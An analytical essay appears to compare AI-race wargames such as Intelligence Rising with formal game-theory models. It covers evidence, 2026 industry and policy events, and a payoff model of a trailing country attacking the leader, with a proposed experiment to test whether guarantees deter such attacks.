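If several exercises report that the side in second place attacks, a reader may reasonably become more confident that a real government in that position would. How much more depends on whether the exercises could have produced different results. Suppose the reader starts at 50%, and a game is three times as likely to report such attacks if real governments would make them as if they would not. One report raises the reader's confidence to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If the second game copied the first one's rules and drew on the same kind of players, it would probably have given the same result whether or not real governments would attack, and confidence should stay close to 75%.

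The AI exercises fall between these two cases. Some openly copy others. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes running the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewriting the scenario for people in the animal welfare movement. Shamir and colleagues took their format from RAND and based their scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which other designers can also read.

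The people who write models and the people who run games overlap too. *Racing to the Precipice* and the role-play that became Intelligence Rising both began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Abraham and colleagues worked on RAND's AGI programme, as did Joel Predd, who led the report on Two Moonshots and whom they thank for feedback on their formal model. Fudenberg and Koh thank Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for conversations and cite the project's work on sabotage.

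Intelligence Rising and RAND's formal model had similar funders. The Long Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, provided the first funding for research on Intelligence Rising. The funders of RAND's model include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Founders Pledge, which also have ties to the movement. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that donors have no influence over findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. But funders choose which questions to support, and these funders were already worried about an AI catastrophe.

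When a RAND exercise and a RAND model contain the same variables, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The shared findings may still be right, and Predd's comments may well have improved the model.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the designers, players and rules all differ. Fernández Domingos and Han's online race comes closer to this. Players could not attack, but those who had fallen behind still took more risks with safety. *Racing to the Precipice* also predicts that weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own capability. The support is still imperfect, because a trailing player in the online race could choose the unsafe option without risking a setback. A surprising result, such as players rarely attacking under rules that rewarded attacks, would be even more convincing.

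### The call to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and wrote that "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, Gulf News reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

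Amodei's statement does not really test the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment, although it seems to contradict it. Those teams had finished a transformative system and had to decide whether to switch it on. Amodei was writing about the pace of development before that point, when, according to the game's facilitators, some teams did agree to pause. Company players also praised safety more than they practised it, so public statements fit the games quite well. Cheng (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

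The call does not show which formal model is right either. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing, so each has a reason to call for an enforced joint slowdown. In a game with two equilibria, each also has a reason to call for a joint slowdown, and would keep to it without enforcement if it trusted the others. Some critics offer a third explanation, that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to see whether a company slowed down after its rivals did, with nobody forcing it to. Fudenberg and Koh's paper tries to explain when pacing could work, but it appeared after Amodei's essay and cites it, so it cannot count as having predicted the call.

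### Restricted releases, the Pentagon and remote chips

Anthropic's November 2026 release of two AI systems is closer to a decision about deployment. According to the company's announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply to use Mythos.

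Neither system is transformative AI in the game's sense, so the release cannot refute the finding that no team waits. It does show that companies have options besides full deployment and waiting. A company can sell a restricted version to most customers and give a few of them more access, which brings in money while limiting some kinds of misuse. Restricting customers' access would do much less about the danger that the dice represented in Intelligence Rising, which was that a developer could not control its own system.

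The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is relevant to another finding, that American companies typically side with their government. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

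One company's dispute cannot refute a claim about what companies typically do. The facilitators had also anticipated this argument, and they describe autonomous weapons as a common source of tension between the American government and its technology companies. In quite a few games the companies agreed to build such weapons in return for government resources, and sometimes they refused. Players who wanted control of a company in the games usually tried to partner with it or nationalise it, whereas the Pentagon treated a leading American developer as a security risk. This is a problem for any formal model in which a country and its companies act as one player, since a government that punishes its leading company may slow its own side down.

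The third event is a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad to access chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

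In Intelligence Rising, disruptions to chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they increased mistrust. Moonshot's estimate agrees with the finding on progress, but it is a forecast by a company with an interest in the rule, and two weeks is too short to see an effect. The games also differed in that China typically cut off Taiwan's exports and American companies suffered. The rule could still become a fair test if someone recorded predictions now, such as how long Chinese laboratories will take between major releases in 2027 and whether Beijing will retaliate. The Abraham game yields no prediction about such disruptions because its countries can speed themselves up but cannot slow each other down.

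### Using the methods together

Role-play games are good at revealing moves that a formal model lacks, and a formal model can show exactly what such a move would change. Researchers can then test the model's conclusion by running a game many times. One such missing move is the runner-up's option to attack, which Abraham and colleagues left out of their model. Their shared cost includes the danger of conflict between great powers, but no country in the model decides to start one.

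Intelligence Rising includes both an attack by the runner-up and a possible remedy, which is to guarantee the loser's independence. Formal models could include this guarantee as a variable, though the game's facilitators cannot say how strong it would have to be.

**The model states it exactly.** Take the earlier numbers, in which finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 4, and racing adds a shared cost of 1. Now let the runner-up attack just before the leader finishes. The attack succeeds with probability s and reopens the race, giving each side an even chance of winning. Whether or not it succeeds, it costs each side w in damage and retaliation. The runner-up should attack if

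s(A − B)/2 > w,

where A and B are the values of finishing first and second. With s at 0.5 and w at 1, the left side is 1.5, so it attacks.

Both countries can foresee this when they choose their pace. The leader now expects a payoff of 7.5 instead of 10, because it may lose its lead and will certainly suffer some damage. The runner-up expects 4.5 instead of 4. The difference between first and second place shrinks from 6 to 3, which changes both countries' incentives.

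| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 at baseline** | 6, 6 | 4.4, 5.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 5.6, 4.4 | 5, 5 |

When neither country could attack, each accelerated whatever the other did. Now that attacks are possible, a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline should do the same, since its expected payoff is 6 rather than 5.6. The threat of sabotage has ended the prisoner's dilemma, as Hendrycks and colleagues would hope. But even when neither country accelerates, the one that finishes second still attacks, so each expects only 6 from mutual restraint, the same as it got from a race without attacks.

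A guarantee works better in this example. The runner-up stops attacking once finishing second is worth more than 6. Suppose the leader promises to share some benefits and respect its rival's independence, so that finishing first is worth 9 and finishing second is worth 7. If the runner-up believes the promise, it has no reason to attack, and each country can expect 8 from mutual restraint.

However, the calculation omits the harm that an attack itself can cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, deprived players of some of their safety research, and encouraged them to deploy in a hurry. If an attack adds more than 0.5 to the expected harm on each side, the runner-up in the example should not attack even without a guarantee. Players who attacked may have overlooked this danger, or cared only about winning,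 as the victory conditions encouraged them to.

Researchers could test the result by running the game with many groups, all starting from the same position with the rival one turn from finishing. Half the groups, chosen at random, would be told that a treaty with inspections protects the loser's independence. In a separate random split, half would score points only for finishing first, while the others would also score points for finishing second if they stayed safe and independent.

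If the model is right and players follow the scoring, the treaty should reduce attacks mainly in the groups where second place earns points. If it also reduces attacks in the groups where only first place counts, players care about independence for its own sake. If it doesn't reduce attacks in any group, players may not trust the treaty, or they may expect an attack to have smaller downsides than the model assumes. Players' written reasons would help the researchers decide which of the model's numbers to change before solving it again.

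To reliably detect a drop in attacks from 50% to 20%, the researchers would need about 40 groups in each of the four conditions, or 800 players in groups of five, compared with 580 players in the International Crisis Wargame. The researchers could save effort by first running the game with language models to find faults in the rules, and by playing only the final turn, which might take an hour.

The experiment would show how players respond when second place becomes more valuable, but not how much the Chinese or American government would value second place, or whether either would believe the other's promise. An analyst would have to estimate both from other evidence, such as how the two governments have treated earlier agreements, and then compare the result with the model's threshold.
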